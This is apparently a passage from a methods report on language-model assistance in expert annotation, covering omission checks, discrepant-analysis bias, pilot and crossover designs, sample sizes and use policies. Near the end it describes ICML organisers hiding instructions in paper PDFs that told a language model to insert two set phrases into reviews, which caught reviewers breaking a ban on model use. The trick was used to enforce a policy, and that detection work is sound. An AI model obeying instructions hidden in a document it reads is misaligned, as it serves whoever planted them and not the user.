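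### Looking for omissions

A model that checks a draft for omissions will find some kinds more easily than others. In the main SciPaths test, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to list what a contribution depended on from a description of the contribution alone. It recovered 46% of the pretrained models that served as starting points but only 12% of the core methods. Pretrained models have names that appear prominently in papers, whereas a core method may be one step in a training procedure. A model given the whole paper should do much better. When given the paper and evidence of later use, a pipeline built on Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an F1 of about 0.60 against the experts' lists. Even so, if a model reports no missing core methods, an expert should not take that as evidence that the draft contains them all.

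Most suggestions in the main test were also wrong, or at least absent from the experts' lists. Only 16% of the dependencies Gemini proposed matched an item on those lists. Annotators who use the model only to check for omissions can therefore gradually fill their lists with relevant but unnecessary items. Asking the model which items the contribution could do without would encourage them to remove such items.

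Both questions still direct the expert's attention to places where the model disagrees with the draft, so neither will reveal a mistake that the expert and the model share.

### When only disagreements are reopened

Researchers who evaluate medical tests call this design discrepant analysis. They compare a new test with an imperfect older one, and when the results differ, they use a third, more reliable test to decide which was right. When the first two tests agree, the researchers accept the result without checking it, even though both tests may be wrong.

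The following invented example applies the design to annotation. An expert labels 100 citations as "background" or "use" before seeing a model's labels.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's draft right | 72 | 10 | 82 |
| Expert's draft wrong | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The expert and the model disagree on 10 + 12 = 22 citations. Suppose the expert reopens all 22 and gets every one right. The labels improve from 82% to 94% correct, which is a real benefit. But the six remaining errors are all ones that the model also made, so a test on these labels counts them in its favour. The model matches 72 + 12 + 6 = 90 of the finished labels, although it is right on only 84. With two possible labels, and if the expert settles every disagreement correctly,

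measured accuracy = true accuracy + share of items on which both were wrong

The unrevised drafts would have produced the opposite error, understating the model's accuracy by six points, because the model matches only 72 + 6 = 78 of them. Reopening the disagreements improved the labels but reversed the bias. More care with the 22 disputed citations can't remove it, because the remaining errors are among the 78 that were not reopened.

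Checking for errors only where human and model answers disagree can affect a published comparison of their accuracy. *Hallucination vs interpretation* (Long, Boscardin and colleagues, 2025), a study of data extraction, compared GPT-4o's answers with those of human reviewers on 17 questions about each of 187 publications, or 3,179 answers in all. It searched for errors only in the 769 cases where the two disagreed. It found that 4.37% of the total were inaccurate human answers and 1.51% were inaccurate AI answers, and concluded that people were nearly three times as likely to be inaccurate.

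These percentages correspond to about 139 human errors and 48 AI errors. Nobody checked the other 2,410 answers, where any mistake would count as an error for both the humans and the AI. If 2% of those answers were wrong, the totals would each rise by 48, to 187 and 96, and humans would have made about twice as many errors as the AI instead of three times as many. The 2% is hypothetical, and the real rate can't be determined from the study.

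### Reopening some of the agreements

The remedy is to reopen a random sample of the undisputed items along with the disputed ones. In the example, the project might draw 26 of the 78 citations on which the expert and the model agreed. On average, the sample would contain two of the six shared errors. The project would then estimate 78 × 2/26 = 6 errors among all the undisputed citations. Subtracting those six from the model's 90 matches gives its true score of 84.

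A sample this small would contain none of the six errors about 8% of the time, and the project would then wrongly conclude that the model's score of 90 was sound. Correcting the two errors in an average sample would also leave four in the labels. The sample is therefore more useful for estimating how many shared errors remain than for removing them.

Reviewers who know that a citation is undisputed have a reason to approve it quickly, so the project should mix disputed and undisputed citations among the reopened items and hide both earlier labels. A second expert is a better reviewer than the first, who may misread the passage the same way again.

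A reviewer can recheck an item that appears on both the expert's and the model's dependency lists and ask whether it was really necessary. But if both lists omit the image encoder, no sample of listed items will include it. To find such omissions, another expert also has to read some randomly chosen papers and write new dependency lists without seeing the first expert's lists or the model's.

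## Designing a pilot that compares assisted and unassisted annotators

Chamoun and colleagues let SciPaths annotators consult a model because a pilot had found similar agreement among assisted and unassisted annotators. Such a pilot is a small study, run before full annotation, that compares assisted and unassisted work on the same kind of item. How much it can show depends on who labels which papers, what the project records and how many decisions it collects.

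### The SciPaths pilot

The pilot annotators read eight papers. They all picked out the same ten contributions, and each annotator then listed what every contribution depended on. For each pair of annotators, the team matched items that meant the same thing in different words and calculated

agreement = items that both annotators included / items that either included

The pairs' averages ranged from 69.3% to 78.1%, with an overall average of 74.1%. SciPaths also measured agreement on what it calls grounding, which is whether annotators linked a dependency to the same earlier work. This agreement ranged from 86.7% to 92.7% and averaged 90.3%. It covers only dependencies that both annotators listed, so an assisted annotator who added an unnecessary item would lower the first figure but not the second.

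Chamoun and colleagues write in the main text that two annotators used models and the rest did not, and in the appendix that two worked without models and the rest used them. Both statements can be true only if there were four annotators, two in each condition. Four annotators form six pairs: one assisted, one unassisted and four with one person from each condition.

The comparison of assisted with unassisted agreement is therefore between one pair of annotators and another, and one pair may agree more than the other for reasons unrelated to the model. Most disagreements in the pilot were about whether to list a minor component separately. Two annotators who both like to split a method into small parts will agree often, with or without help. Chamoun and colleagues give only the range of agreement for the six pairs, so a reader can't tell where in that range the assisted pair fell.

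Ten contributions are also too few for a precise average. Suppose that a pair's agreement varies from one contribution to the next with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points (an assumed figure). The 95% margin of error for that pair's average is then

2.26 × 20 / √10 ≈ 14 points

The multiplier is 2.26 instead of the usual 1.96 because the sample is small. A pair that averaged 74% in the pilot might average between 60% and 88% over many more contributions. The margin on the difference between two pairs would be about 20 points if their results on each contribution were unrelated, and about 14 if the same contributions tended to be hard for both pairs, with a correlation of 0.5. In either case, the pilot could easily have missed a true difference of 10 points.

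### How copying changes agreement

Even a precise measure of agreement would not show whether assistance improved the lists. Suppose annotators A and B each list five dependencies and have four in common. They have listed six different dependencies between them, so their agreement is 4/6, or 67%. If a model suggests the same extra item to both and both add it, agreement rises to 5/7, or 71%, whether or not the contribution needed that item. If only A has a model and adds an item that both had wrongly left out, agreement falls to 4/7, or 57%, even though A's list is better.

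The SciPaths annotators used different models, which makes identical suggestions less likely but doesn't rule them out, because different models share many of their mistakes. When everyone sees the same suggestions, agreement can rise sharply. In the experiment with 410 crowdworkers, the share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators of an excerpt chose was 8% when they could not see the labels and 38% when the form already highlighted them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* warns that shared suggestions inherently raise agreement between annotators, so a project that treats the rise as a sign of reliability is assuming that the model's reading is more correct than theirs.

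Chamoun and colleagues do not report how long the pilot annotators took, so we can't tell from the pilot whether the help saved time either. The results are consistent with the assistance being harmless, and they make it less likely that it drastically disrupted the lists. But at 45 to 60 minutes each, the 40 lists would have taken the annotators about 30 to 40 hours, which could have gone to a more informative comparison.

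### Arranging people and papers

In a parallel-group design, each annotator works in only one condition. This prevents annotators from carrying habits picked up from the model into unassisted work, but it means the two groups contain different people. Random assignment evens out the differences between people when there are hundreds of crowdworkers, but does little for a team of four. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points across experts, and each condition has two experts, the difference in mean accuracy between the groups has a standard error of 5 points, however many papers they label.

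A project can at least remove differences between papers by having different people label the same papers with and without assistance, as Gartlehner and colleagues did in live reviews. Disagreements are then easy to investigate because both records describe the same document.

In a crossover design, each annotator works in both conditions, on different papers, so differences in how carefully people work affect both conditions. Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, with five reviewers at a Japanese centre for infectious diseases. Each reviewer worked through four papers about mpox, some with a summary from OpenAI's o3 model and some without. The web form revealed the condition just before each task, so nobody could assign an easy paper to a particular condition.

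A Latin square, which Choi and colleagues used with their policy experts, balances both annotators and papers across conditions. The version below would suit a pilot like that of SciPaths, with four annotators and eight papers in two sets of four.

| Annotator | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| A | Set 1, alone | Set 2, with model |
| B | Set 2, alone | Set 1, with model |
| C | Set 1, with model | Set 2, alone |
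| D | Set 2, with model | Set 1, alone |

Two annotators label each set without the model, and two label it with the model. A and D label set 1 unassisted and set 2 assisted, while B and C do the reverse. Half of the annotators start with the model. If A and D think alike, their agreement will be high in both conditions and won't look like an effect of the model. This design requires no more annotation than the actual pilot did.

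A much larger trial applied the same principle to a tool that did not rely on a language model. In *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction*, Saldanha, Schmid and colleagues (2016) planned to test software that shows a paper beside the extraction form and lets people mark the passage behind each answer. They would compare three methods: one person extracting with the software and a second verifying, the same without the software, and two people extracting independently without it. Each of 24 pairs, with one less and one more experienced person, would work on six articles, two with each method. The pairs would follow six different orders, and three pairs would work on every article, each using a different method. Saldanha, Smith and colleagues later reported the result in the title of their conference abstract, *Data Abstraction Assistant, a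 new tool, saves time without compromising the accuracy*.

### Learning and carry-over

Annotators get faster and more consistent with practice, and in a crossover this can look like an effect of the model. Suppose an annotator takes 50 minutes over a paper at first, practice saves 6 minutes in the second half of the pilot, and the model saves 10. If everyone works alone first, the average falls from 50 minutes to 34, and the model appears to save 16. Annotators who start with the model take 40 minutes with it and later 44 without it, so it appears to save only 4. If half of the annotators start with the model and half start alone, the average apparent saving is 10 minutes, which is the true figure.

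Balancing the order does not remove carry-over, which is an effect of one condition that persists into the next. Annotators who have watched a model search a paper may then search faster on their own. If this saves them another 4 minutes when they work alone, their unassisted time falls from 44 to 40 minutes, their apparent saving is 0, and the average saving for the whole pilot drops from 10 to 8 minutes. Labels can also carry over. An annotator who has repeatedly seen a model list training data as a dependency may begin to list it when working alone. The later unassisted labels then resemble the model's, and the pilot underestimates the label shift.

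Having everyone work alone first would keep the model from influencing the unassisted labels, but the effects of practice and assistance would again be confounded. A better check is to keep the balanced order and compare the unassisted work of people who started alone (A and B in the arrangement above) with that of people who started with the model (C and D). If they differ markedly, the project can use only the data from the first half of the pilot. This gives a parallel-group comparison without carry-over, but it is less precise because it uses half the data. Saldanha and colleagues included the order of methods in their statistical model for a similar reason.

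In their study of the LEADS model, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned each task to the assisted or unassisted condition. This evens out the effects of practice very well because both conditions occur throughout the study. But it also gives annotators the most opportunity to carry habits from one condition to the other, which matters more for judgements than for copying numbers.

Training before the pilot reduces the learning that happens during it. Saldanha and colleagues required participants to learn the software before they received their first article. In an annotation project, both groups should also practise with the guidelines before the pilot, and the assisted group should practise with the model, using papers that are not in the pilot.

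### Testing the permission, not the click

SciPaths annotators were free to use a model or ignore it. To test this policy, a pilot should compare papers where annotators were allowed to use the model with papers where they were not, and count every paper in the first group as assisted, even if the annotator never opened the model. Statisticians call this an intention-to-treat analysis, and Saldanha et al. and Ishikane et al. both specified it.

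Comparing the papers on which annotators consulted the model with all the others can make a helpful model look harmful, because people tend to ask for help with hard papers. If an annotator consults the model only on the hardest third, those papers will probably take longer and contain more errors than the rest, even if the model helped with every one of them. Records of use are still worth keeping, because a pilot in which hardly anyone opened the model can't show what would happen if everyone did.

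### Four outcomes to record

The recorded time should cover all the annotator's work on a paper, including reading, prompting and correcting. Saldanha and colleagues planned for the software to log time spent on each part of the form, for participants to time one part themselves, and for participants to report the time for each step in a survey. The automatic log depends less on memory, but it keeps running when someone leaves the computer, so the other two measures help catch implausible entries. Under draft-first review, timing drafting, consulting and finalising separately shows where any time is saved.

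Ishikane and colleagues' form automatically recorded the time from the start of data entry to submission. That time included assessing the paper and proposing a clinical action, which the reviewers did without the model's help. Variation in how long those steps took made any time saved on the summaries harder to detect.

An accuracy comparison needs reference answers from people who have not seen the model's output. For their trial of the extraction software, Saldanha and colleagues had two experienced investigators extract all 48 articles independently and settle their differences, and a computer program compared participants' entries with the result. Much of the work was wording the questions and answer options precisely enough that a mismatch would mean an error rather than a misunderstanding. They also decided not to count extra entries as errors. That rule may suit a form with fixed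 fields, but it would be a poor one for dependency lists, where the most likely harm from a model is that it adds items the contribution did not need.

When annotators produce lists, a project could ask two further experts to write their own lists, then pool these with every item the pilot annotators proposed. The experts would judge whether each pooled item is necessary, seeing the items in random order and without the annotators' reasons. Experts may recognise valid dependencies in the pool that they did not think of themselves. By writing their own lists first, they may also find items that everyone in the pilot missed.

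The accuracy test must also be difficult enough to reveal a loss. Ishikane and colleagues found 100% accuracy in both conditions and concluded that assistance was safe. Challener and O’Horo (2026), in *Comment on “Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System”*, object that the form covered items such as the paper's theme, time and place, which a reader could find in the abstract, but no effect estimates or denominators. If both groups can answer every question easily, they will score the same even if the model would mislead them about harder ones.

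The pilot should measure how often assisted and unassisted annotators agree with the assisting model. To do this, the project should run the model on every pilot paper, including those that people label alone, and save the output. Comparing the two agreement rates is the most direct way to measure how far assistance shifts labels towards the model, and it needs no reference answers. If the labels will be used in a future benchmark, the comparison also measures how much assistance would raise the model's own score.

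Label frequencies for citations are the share of items in each category. For dependency lists, they are the list's length, its mix of roles and the share of items that annotators mark as unmapped. Gemini 3.1 Pro found pretrained models much more easily than core methods, so pretrained models might make up a larger share of assisted lists. Frequencies can stay the same while individual labels change, which could have happened in Akter and colleagues' study, so they can only supplement an item-by-item comparison.

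### What a saved draft adds

Draft-first review allows a further comparison because the annotator produces two records of each item. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual dataset on what texts reveal about their speakers, annotators saw the model's output only after making an initial judgement, partly so that the team could compare the two. The model sometimes found labels that people had overlooked, such as "vegetarian" for an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!"

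The change from draft to final label shows what annotators did after they consulted the model. It doesn't show what they would have done if no model had been available, because people may draft less carefully when they expect a second look. Unassisted annotators are needed to measure that effect:

total effect = (assisted draft − unassisted label) + (assisted final label − assisted draft)

Suppose unassisted annotators find 80% of the necessary dependencies, while annotators who expect to consult a model find 76% in their drafts and 82% after consulting it. A project that saved only the drafts and final lists would credit the model with a gain of 6 points. The gain over unassisted work is 2 points, because the assisted annotators drafted less carefully and started 4 points lower.

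### Hiding the condition from the judges

Adjudicators who trust or distrust the model may judge borderline answers accordingly, so Gartlehner and colleagues hid the method from theirs. Annotators can't be blinded in this way because they know whether they have seen a suggestion.

Hiding a column heading may not conceal the source of an annotation, because model-written text is often recognisable. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction*, a study protocol from June 2026, calls for removing remarks such as "mean age was not available, therefore I provided median age" before an adjudicator sees the records. It also requires the editor to keep whatever the data item needs. In a dependency pilot, polished reasons would be the most obvious clue, so adjudicators could judge the items before seeing the reasons and assess the reasons separately.

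### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A result is statistically significant if it would be unlikely to arise by chance if there were no true difference. A small pilot can fail to reach significance because the conditions are alike or because it has too little data to distinguish them. In Ishikane and colleagues' study, assistance saved an estimated 7.9 minutes per paper, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 1.5 minutes to a saving of 17.3 minutes. The difference was not significant (p = 0.099), but this does not show that the model saved no time.

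The trial was also too small to establish that assistance preserves accuracy, even on its easy questions. All nine assisted summaries and all eleven unassisted ones were correct, but if assisted reviewers made mistakes in 28% of summaries on average, they would still get nine out of nine right about one time in 20.

To show that assisted and unassisted work are equivalent, a project has to state in advance the largest difference it would tolerate, called the equivalence margin. The project may claim equivalence if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between minus and plus the margin. The usual test uses a 90% interval, which allows a 5% risk of error at each end. The invented results below use a margin of 3 percentage points for accuracy.

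| Assisted minus unassisted accuracy | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | −6.0 to +4.0 | No | Not shown |
| −1.0 | −2.5 to +0.5 | No | Yes |
| −1.5 | −2.6 to −0.4 | Yes | Yes |

A team that tested only for statistical significance would treat the top two results alike, although the top one is compatible with a loss of 6 points. It would also reject assistance in the bottom case, where the loss is real but within the limit the team had set.

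If only a loss matters, the project can run a noninferiority test, as in the RobotReviewer trial reported in *Accuracy and Efficiency of Machine Learning-Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessments*. The test ignores the upper end of the interval, which suits accuracy because labels that are more accurate than expected are not a problem. Agreement with the assisting model has to be treated differently, because there the concern is a rise.

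The margin should depend on how the labels will be used. If a benchmark needs to separate models that score 2 points apart, a rise of 5 points in agreement with the assisting model is too much, because it could put that model ahead of a better competitor. A margin of 1 point would be safer. A larger margin could be acceptable for a review that uses the labels only to describe which treatments researchers have studied. The pilot's designers should choose the margin before seeing the results, because afterwards they could pick one wide enough to contain almost any interval.

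The SciPaths pilot had no stated margin. With the assumed standard deviation of 20 points, its interval for the difference between the assisted and unassisted pairs would have been far too wide to fit within a margin of 5 points, or even 10.

### How many decisions a pilot needs

Suppose one condition is right 90% of the time and the other 85%, and the project wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If every decision is independent, the number needed in each condition is

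n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 682

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of decisions needed. Showing that the two conditions are equivalent can take even more. If annotators are right 90% of the time in both, a project needs about 1,700 decisions in each for an 80% chance of showing that accuracy is equivalent to within 3 percentage points.

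Decisions about the same paper are not independent, since a badly written paper causes several errors at once. The correction from the discussion of Choi and colleagues' experiment, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, applies here with m as the number of decisions per paper. With 20 fields per paper and a correlation of 0.1, the correction is 2.9, so each condition needs about 1,980 decisions from 99 papers. Adding fields helps little, because with 44 fields per paper the correction rises to 5.3 and the project still needs 82 papers. A team that has capacity for more annotation should usually add papers rather than more fields.

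This calculation assumes that the conditions use different papers. If people label the same papers in both conditions, a hard paper lowers both scores, so much of its effect on the difference cancels out. Suppose that only the assisted label is right on 7.5% of decisions, and only the unassisted label is right on 2.5%. The difference is again 5 points, but about 310 decisions made in both conditions would be enough to detect it, before any correction for clustering. Some correction is still necessary if the model helps with some papers and misleads people about others.

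Such numbers are hard to reach with dependency lists. With five items per list and a correlation of 0.1, a comparison on different papers would need about 190 lists in each condition, or 380 in total, more than the 262 in the finished benchmark. Using the same papers in both conditions might halve this, but that is still far more than a pilot with ten contributions could provide.

A shift in annotators' answers towards the model's can be much easier to detect than a change in accuracy, because it can be much larger. By the same formula, about 46 independent decisions in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in agreement as large as the one in Choi and colleagues' experiment, from 43.9% to 71.5%. With the correction of 2.9, the number is about 134, which seven papers with 20 decisions each would supply. A small pilot should therefore make agreement with the assisting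 model its main outcome and treat its accuracy figures as rough estimates. Finding no shift would rule out only a large one. None of these formulas allows for differences between annotators, which a team of four can't measure well.

The sample size needed to detect a time saving has to be calculated separately. Ishikane and colleagues chose 20 evaluations to detect a saving of 10 minutes, but times varied more than they had expected. Judging by the width of their interval, they would have needed nearly 60 evaluations for an 80% chance of detecting the 7.9-minute saving they observed.

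A pilot's precision is also easy to overestimate. Saldanha and colleagues calculated that even if abstraction times had a standard deviation of 48 minutes, the standard error of the difference between two methods would be no more than 2 minutes. They divided 48 by 24, but they should have divided it by the square root of 24, which gives 9.8 minutes. With times that variable, the trial would have had only about an even chance of detecting a saving of 20 minutes. Saldanha and colleagues expected less variation, which would reduce the standard error in proportion.

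### A protocol from June 2026

The protocol mentioned above, *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), describes a study in which two teams of two will extract data from the same 100 randomly chosen trials of treatments for children. In one team, a person will extract the data, while in the other, a person will prompt Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, to extract them. In both teams, a colleague will verify the results. Everyone will first practise on ten other trials. The researchers will then make no more changes to the prompts, so that they don't tune them to the papers on which they will judge the model.

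A senior researcher will compare the two records without knowing which team produced which, and will settle the differences. This adjudicator will also grade each error by whether it could change the interpretation of the data, so that a rounding error does not count the same as an invented result.

Like the SciPaths pilot, this design has only one team per condition, which is a weakness. If the verifier in the assisted team is more careful than the one in the other team, the effect of that care will look like an effect of the model. The adjudicator will check only the items on which the teams differ, so errors that both teams make will go uncounted, as in the discrepant analysis described earlier. The researchers set no equivalence margin and do not list time among their outcomes, although they present speed as a reason to use such models.

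The researchers allow for some dependence between items. The form has 70 items, but 26 depend on others, such as the result for a primary outcome that the team must first identify correctly. The researchers therefore count 44 items per trial, or 4,400 in all. Difficulties in a single paper may still affect several of its 44 items. If all 4,400 were independent and 83% were correct, the 95% confidence interval would be about 2 points wide. The researchers expect a width of about 7 points, based on earlier calculations. Roughly 440 independent decisions would give the same precision, as would 4,400 decisions with a correlation of about 0.2 within trials.

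Most of these gaps would take little work to close. The teams could swap methods after 50 trials, which would add no extraction work and would separate the model's effect from the team's, apart from any carry-over. A form that logs time could replace the spreadsheet, and the adjudicator could check a random sample of the items on which the teams agree. Setting the margin would take no extra work, but the researchers would have to do it before they see the results.

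## Rules for optional use and what human final judgement requires

Even when a pilot supports allowing a model, annotators need to know what they may ask it, and people who use the labels need to know what the annotators asked. Projects can choose from four main policies.

| Policy | Benefit | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Labels stay independent of models | Experts get no help with slow work or with their own mistakes | Annotators use a model anyway and hide it |
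| Optional use for named purposes | Experts get help where they want it | The project has to define and log each purpose | A permitted question brings back an answer to a forbidden one |
| Use on assigned items only | Assisted and unassisted labels are comparable | Experts go without help on some hard items | Annotators consult a model on the unassisted items too |
| Model labels with human approval | Often the least work per item | Labels lean most strongly towards the model | People approve plausible mistakes |

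In the human audits for *LaunderBench* (2026), which tests whether AI research agents mistake circular sourcing for corroboration, five volunteers had to accept a rule of "no AI assistance, no web search" before they saw any item. The software also hid the machine judges' labels. Banning web search keeps volunteers from seeing the model-written answers that search engines now often show above their results.

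Banning model assistance leaves the experts' own errors in place, and these can be numerous. In *DeepFact* (2026), PhD-level experts independently checked claims in AI-written research reports on their own fields, but were right on only 60.8% of a small set of test claims. They knew their full pay depended on hidden tests, so carelessness is unlikely to be the main cause. But the researchers had picked important and risky claims, so experts would probably do better on simpler records.

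*FormalTCS* (2026), a benchmark built from theoretical computer science papers, states in one sentence that its five annotators use models "only to reduce repetitive annotation effort" and remain "fully responsible for all labels". Copying a theorem into a form is repetitive. Tracing which earlier results a proof depends on requires judgement, but it may also feel repetitive after many papers. SciPaths lists permitted uses, such as checking a draft for omissions, which leaves less room for interpretation.

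Papers that give similar assurances of human control can use models very differently. In *PaperMind* (2026), another benchmark of scientific papers, models helped to write candidate questions and answers as "auxiliary tools rather than decision-making agents". In SciPaths, experts also made the final decision, but the model commented on a list that an expert had already written. A person who starts from a model's candidate answer is much closer to approving model labels than one who writes the list first.

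NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, designed an experiment for 2026 that allows reviewers to use a language model only on assigned papers. For each paper, a volunteer reviewer is randomly assigned to work alone, use a model freely or use it with structured guidance. The conference's own software logs every exchange, and the area chairs who assess the reviews don't know which condition the reviewer was assigned. An annotation project could copy this design, but it would need similar software and annotators willing to work without help even on hard papers.

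Speed is the usual reason for having people approve a model's labels. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* kept this approach for another 160 text fragments because working without the model's labels was slower. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) advises against model annotation when expert disagreement is meaningful or the content is too specialised for the model to have learned. In those cases, it accepts model output only as advice under strict oversight. Expert disagreement is meaningful for many citation labels, and dependency lists for new methods may be too specialised.

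### Authority and independence

Permission to use a language model usually comes with an assurance that a person makes the final decision. Annotators have the authority to reject a suggested label if they can change it without penalty. But their judgement is independent only if they reached the label through their own reading, so that a different suggestion would not have changed it.

Suppose a model labels the ImageNet citation "background". An annotator who is free to change the label reads the sentence, finds "background" reasonable and approves it. Had the model suggested "use", the same annotator might have read the previous sentence as well, found "use" reasonable and approved it. The model determined the label in both cases, even though a person made the final decision.

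This can happen even with a careful annotator, because approving a label means judging whether it is acceptable, not which label fits best. If two labels are defensible, the annotator may approve whichever one the model proposes. The crowdworkers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* accepted most of GPT-4's labels, and the experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions, although both groups had full authority to reject them. Holding annotators responsible for errors gives them a reason to take care, but it doesn't help them notice plausible mistakes.

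The finished dataset doesn't show whether an annotator reached a label alone or approved the model's suggestion, because both labels look the same. For *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), two authors audited GPT-5.4-mini's labels for research ideas, and their average kappa with the model was between 0.81 and 0.93 on three kinds of output. If they chose their own labels first, this is good evidence that the model labels ideas much as they would. If they instead judged whether the model's labels were acceptable, some of the agreement may come from having seen them. A paper that reports such a figure should therefore state whether the annotators chose their own labels before seeing the model's.

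### What a draft and a passage change

Defenders of optional use can reply that experts like those in SciPaths do far more than approve suggestions. Chamoun and colleagues write that model outputs were "never accepted without human verification". Their guidelines require a supporting passage and a reason for every dependency, so accepting a suggestion is nearly as much work as adding an item of one's own, and the expert has less to gain from agreeing. The expert has also already written a list without the model.

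The reply is convincing for items that the expert listed before consulting the model and then left unchanged, but weaker for items that the expert added or changed afterwards. The expert may have checked those carefully, but the model determined which possibilities came up.

Asking for evidence is also better at catching inventions than misreadings. The ImageNet sentence is real and seems to support "background", so an annotator who has already accepted that label can copy the sentence without reading the one before it. When a dependency is missing, there is no passage to check. None of the experiments described so far tested whether requiring evidence reduces label shift, so its protection is plausible but unmeasured.

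### Requirements that others can check

Instead of promising that the human decides, a project can require four things that an outsider could verify.

The annotator should complete the first draft, and the software should save a time-stamped copy before it opens the model. If incomplete drafts were allowed, a hurried annotator could save an empty list and let the model fill it. The project can check for this by comparing the drafts' length with that of lists from people who worked alone. A saved draft records what the annotator thought before using the approved model, but it doesn't prove that the annotator avoided other models.

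Every label needs an evidence passage that the annotator has selected from the paper. Software can catch invented quotations by checking that the passage appears word for word in the paper, but a second expert has to judge whether it supports the label. When annotators mark a dependency as unmapped, they can record which earlier papers seemed to supply it and why those papers turned out not to.

The annotator should also log a reason for each change made after consulting the model, and the reason should refer to the paper so that a colleague can check it. For example, the annotator could write "the training section starts from the earlier encoder's weights" rather than "the model pointed this out." The log also shows how often the annotator switched to the model's answer. If a draft differs from the model's answers on 40 labels and the annotator changes 12 of them to match, the rate is 30%.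 A second expert can then judge those 12 changes without knowing which label came from the model.

Finally, annotators must be free not to use the model, and that freedom depends on deadlines and pay as much as on the written rule. If a project assumed that annotators would use a model and so allowed 30 minutes for a list that takes an expert at least 45, they could hardly refuse to use it.

### Why optional use complicates the analysis

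Even a perfect log of who consulted the model isn't enough to measure the effect of its help, because annotators probably consult it more often on hard items. Items vary greatly in difficulty. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared subject experts' labels for texts from two earlier studies. The experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where language models also agreed, and 60% of the time on texts where the models disagreed.

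In an invented example, a dataset has 100 easy and 100 hard items. Working alone, annotators would match the model on 90% of the easy items and 50% of the hard ones. They consult the model on 20 easy and 80 hard items, and adopt its label in a quarter of the cases where they would have disagreed with it.

| | Consulted | Not consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 20 | 80 |
| Hard items | 80 | 20 |
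| Labels that would match the model without its influence | 58 | 82 |
| Final labels that match the model | 68.5 | 82 |

The model's influence raised its score on the consulted items by 10.5 points. It still scores 13.5 points lower on those items than on the rest, so an analyst who compared the two groups might conclude that the help had not moved labels towards the model.

Comparing items of similar difficulty would help. Among the hard items in the example, the match is 62.5% with consultation and 50% without. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* suggests using disagreement among models to identify difficult texts, which would let a project group items roughly by difficulty. But this measure can miss other things annotators react to, such as an unclear figure or an unfamiliar subfield, and some people ask for help more readily than others. To measure the effect properly,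 the project has to randomly choose which items people label without the model, as it would for an audit sample.

The share of items annotated with assistance can also understate how much the assistance matters. Strong models tend to differ mainly on hard items, so if annotators consulted a model on only a fifth of a benchmark, those items might still determine the ranking.

### ICML's two policies for reviewers

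In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had two policies for its reviewers, one that banned language model use and one that permitted it. Reviewers assess papers rather than label them, but they are also experts, and the conference wants their own judgement.

Policy A bars language models from every stage of reviewing, apart from inadvertent use in tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. Under Policy B, reviewers may use a model to understand the paper, explore related work and polish the finished review. They may not ask it for a summary, strengths and weaknesses, or questions for the authors. In ICML's sample workflow, reviewers write their own summary, overall judgement and three main reasons for it without the model, then return to it only to polish the text. This is stricter than SciPaths' rule because the model never checks the judgement for omissions.

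The ICML 2026 program chairs based the policies partly on two surveys of past reviewers (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025, *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*). In the second survey, about 40% of respondents strongly preferred, as reviewers, a ban, and about 30% strongly preferred the permissive policy. Only 74 of the 500 people contacted replied, so the 40% figure has a margin of error of about 11 points even if they were typical. About 40% of respondents also indicated that going without a model's help in writing would hamper them and might lead them to stop reviewing. A ban on using models in annotation could likewise lead some of a project's few qualified experts to leave.

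Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't realistically enforce parts of Policy B. Because reviewers may polish their text with a model, model-written text no longer proves a violation. Some permitted questions are also close to forbidden ones. For example, a reviewer may ask how a paper overlaps with earlier work, but the answer can largely amount to a judgement of the paper's novelty.

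The rule is stricter for area chairs, who oversee the reviewers. ICML does not permit generative AI in their workflow "in any form". Annotation projects have good reason to treat adjudicators the same way, because if two annotators and the adjudicator all consult the same model, it can mislead all three.

### Use under a ban

Many of ICML's reviewers had asked for the ban, and some broke it anyway. To catch them, the organisers hid instructions in each paper's PDF that told a language model to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by chance. According to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), this exposed 795 reviews by 506 people, all of whom had chosen Policy A or agreed to follow either policy. A person checked every case, and ICML rejected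 497 papers linked to 398 of the reviewers.

The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews, including those under Policy B. Assuming half of all reviews were under Policy A, the rate among them would be about 2%. The true rate was probably higher, because the method mainly caught people who gave a model the PDF and pasted its answer into the form. Only 51 of the 506 people caught had used a model in more than half of their reviews. Most therefore seem to have broken the rule occasionally, which would be hard to spot in an annotator's overall record.

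Concern about hidden use began with crowdworkers. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues found that many of them used language models for a summarising task, and that asking them not to and making copying harder reduced this use but did not end it. More recently, *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* reported that a classifier judged 21% of reviews at ICLR, another machine learning conference, to be entirely AI-generated. That figure is an estimate of use, not of rule-breaking, and the analysis describes such classifiers as imperfect.

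Hidden use of a language model is even harder to detect in annotation, because a label such as "background" has no writing style or telltale phrases. There is more to examine when annotators also write reasons for their labels.

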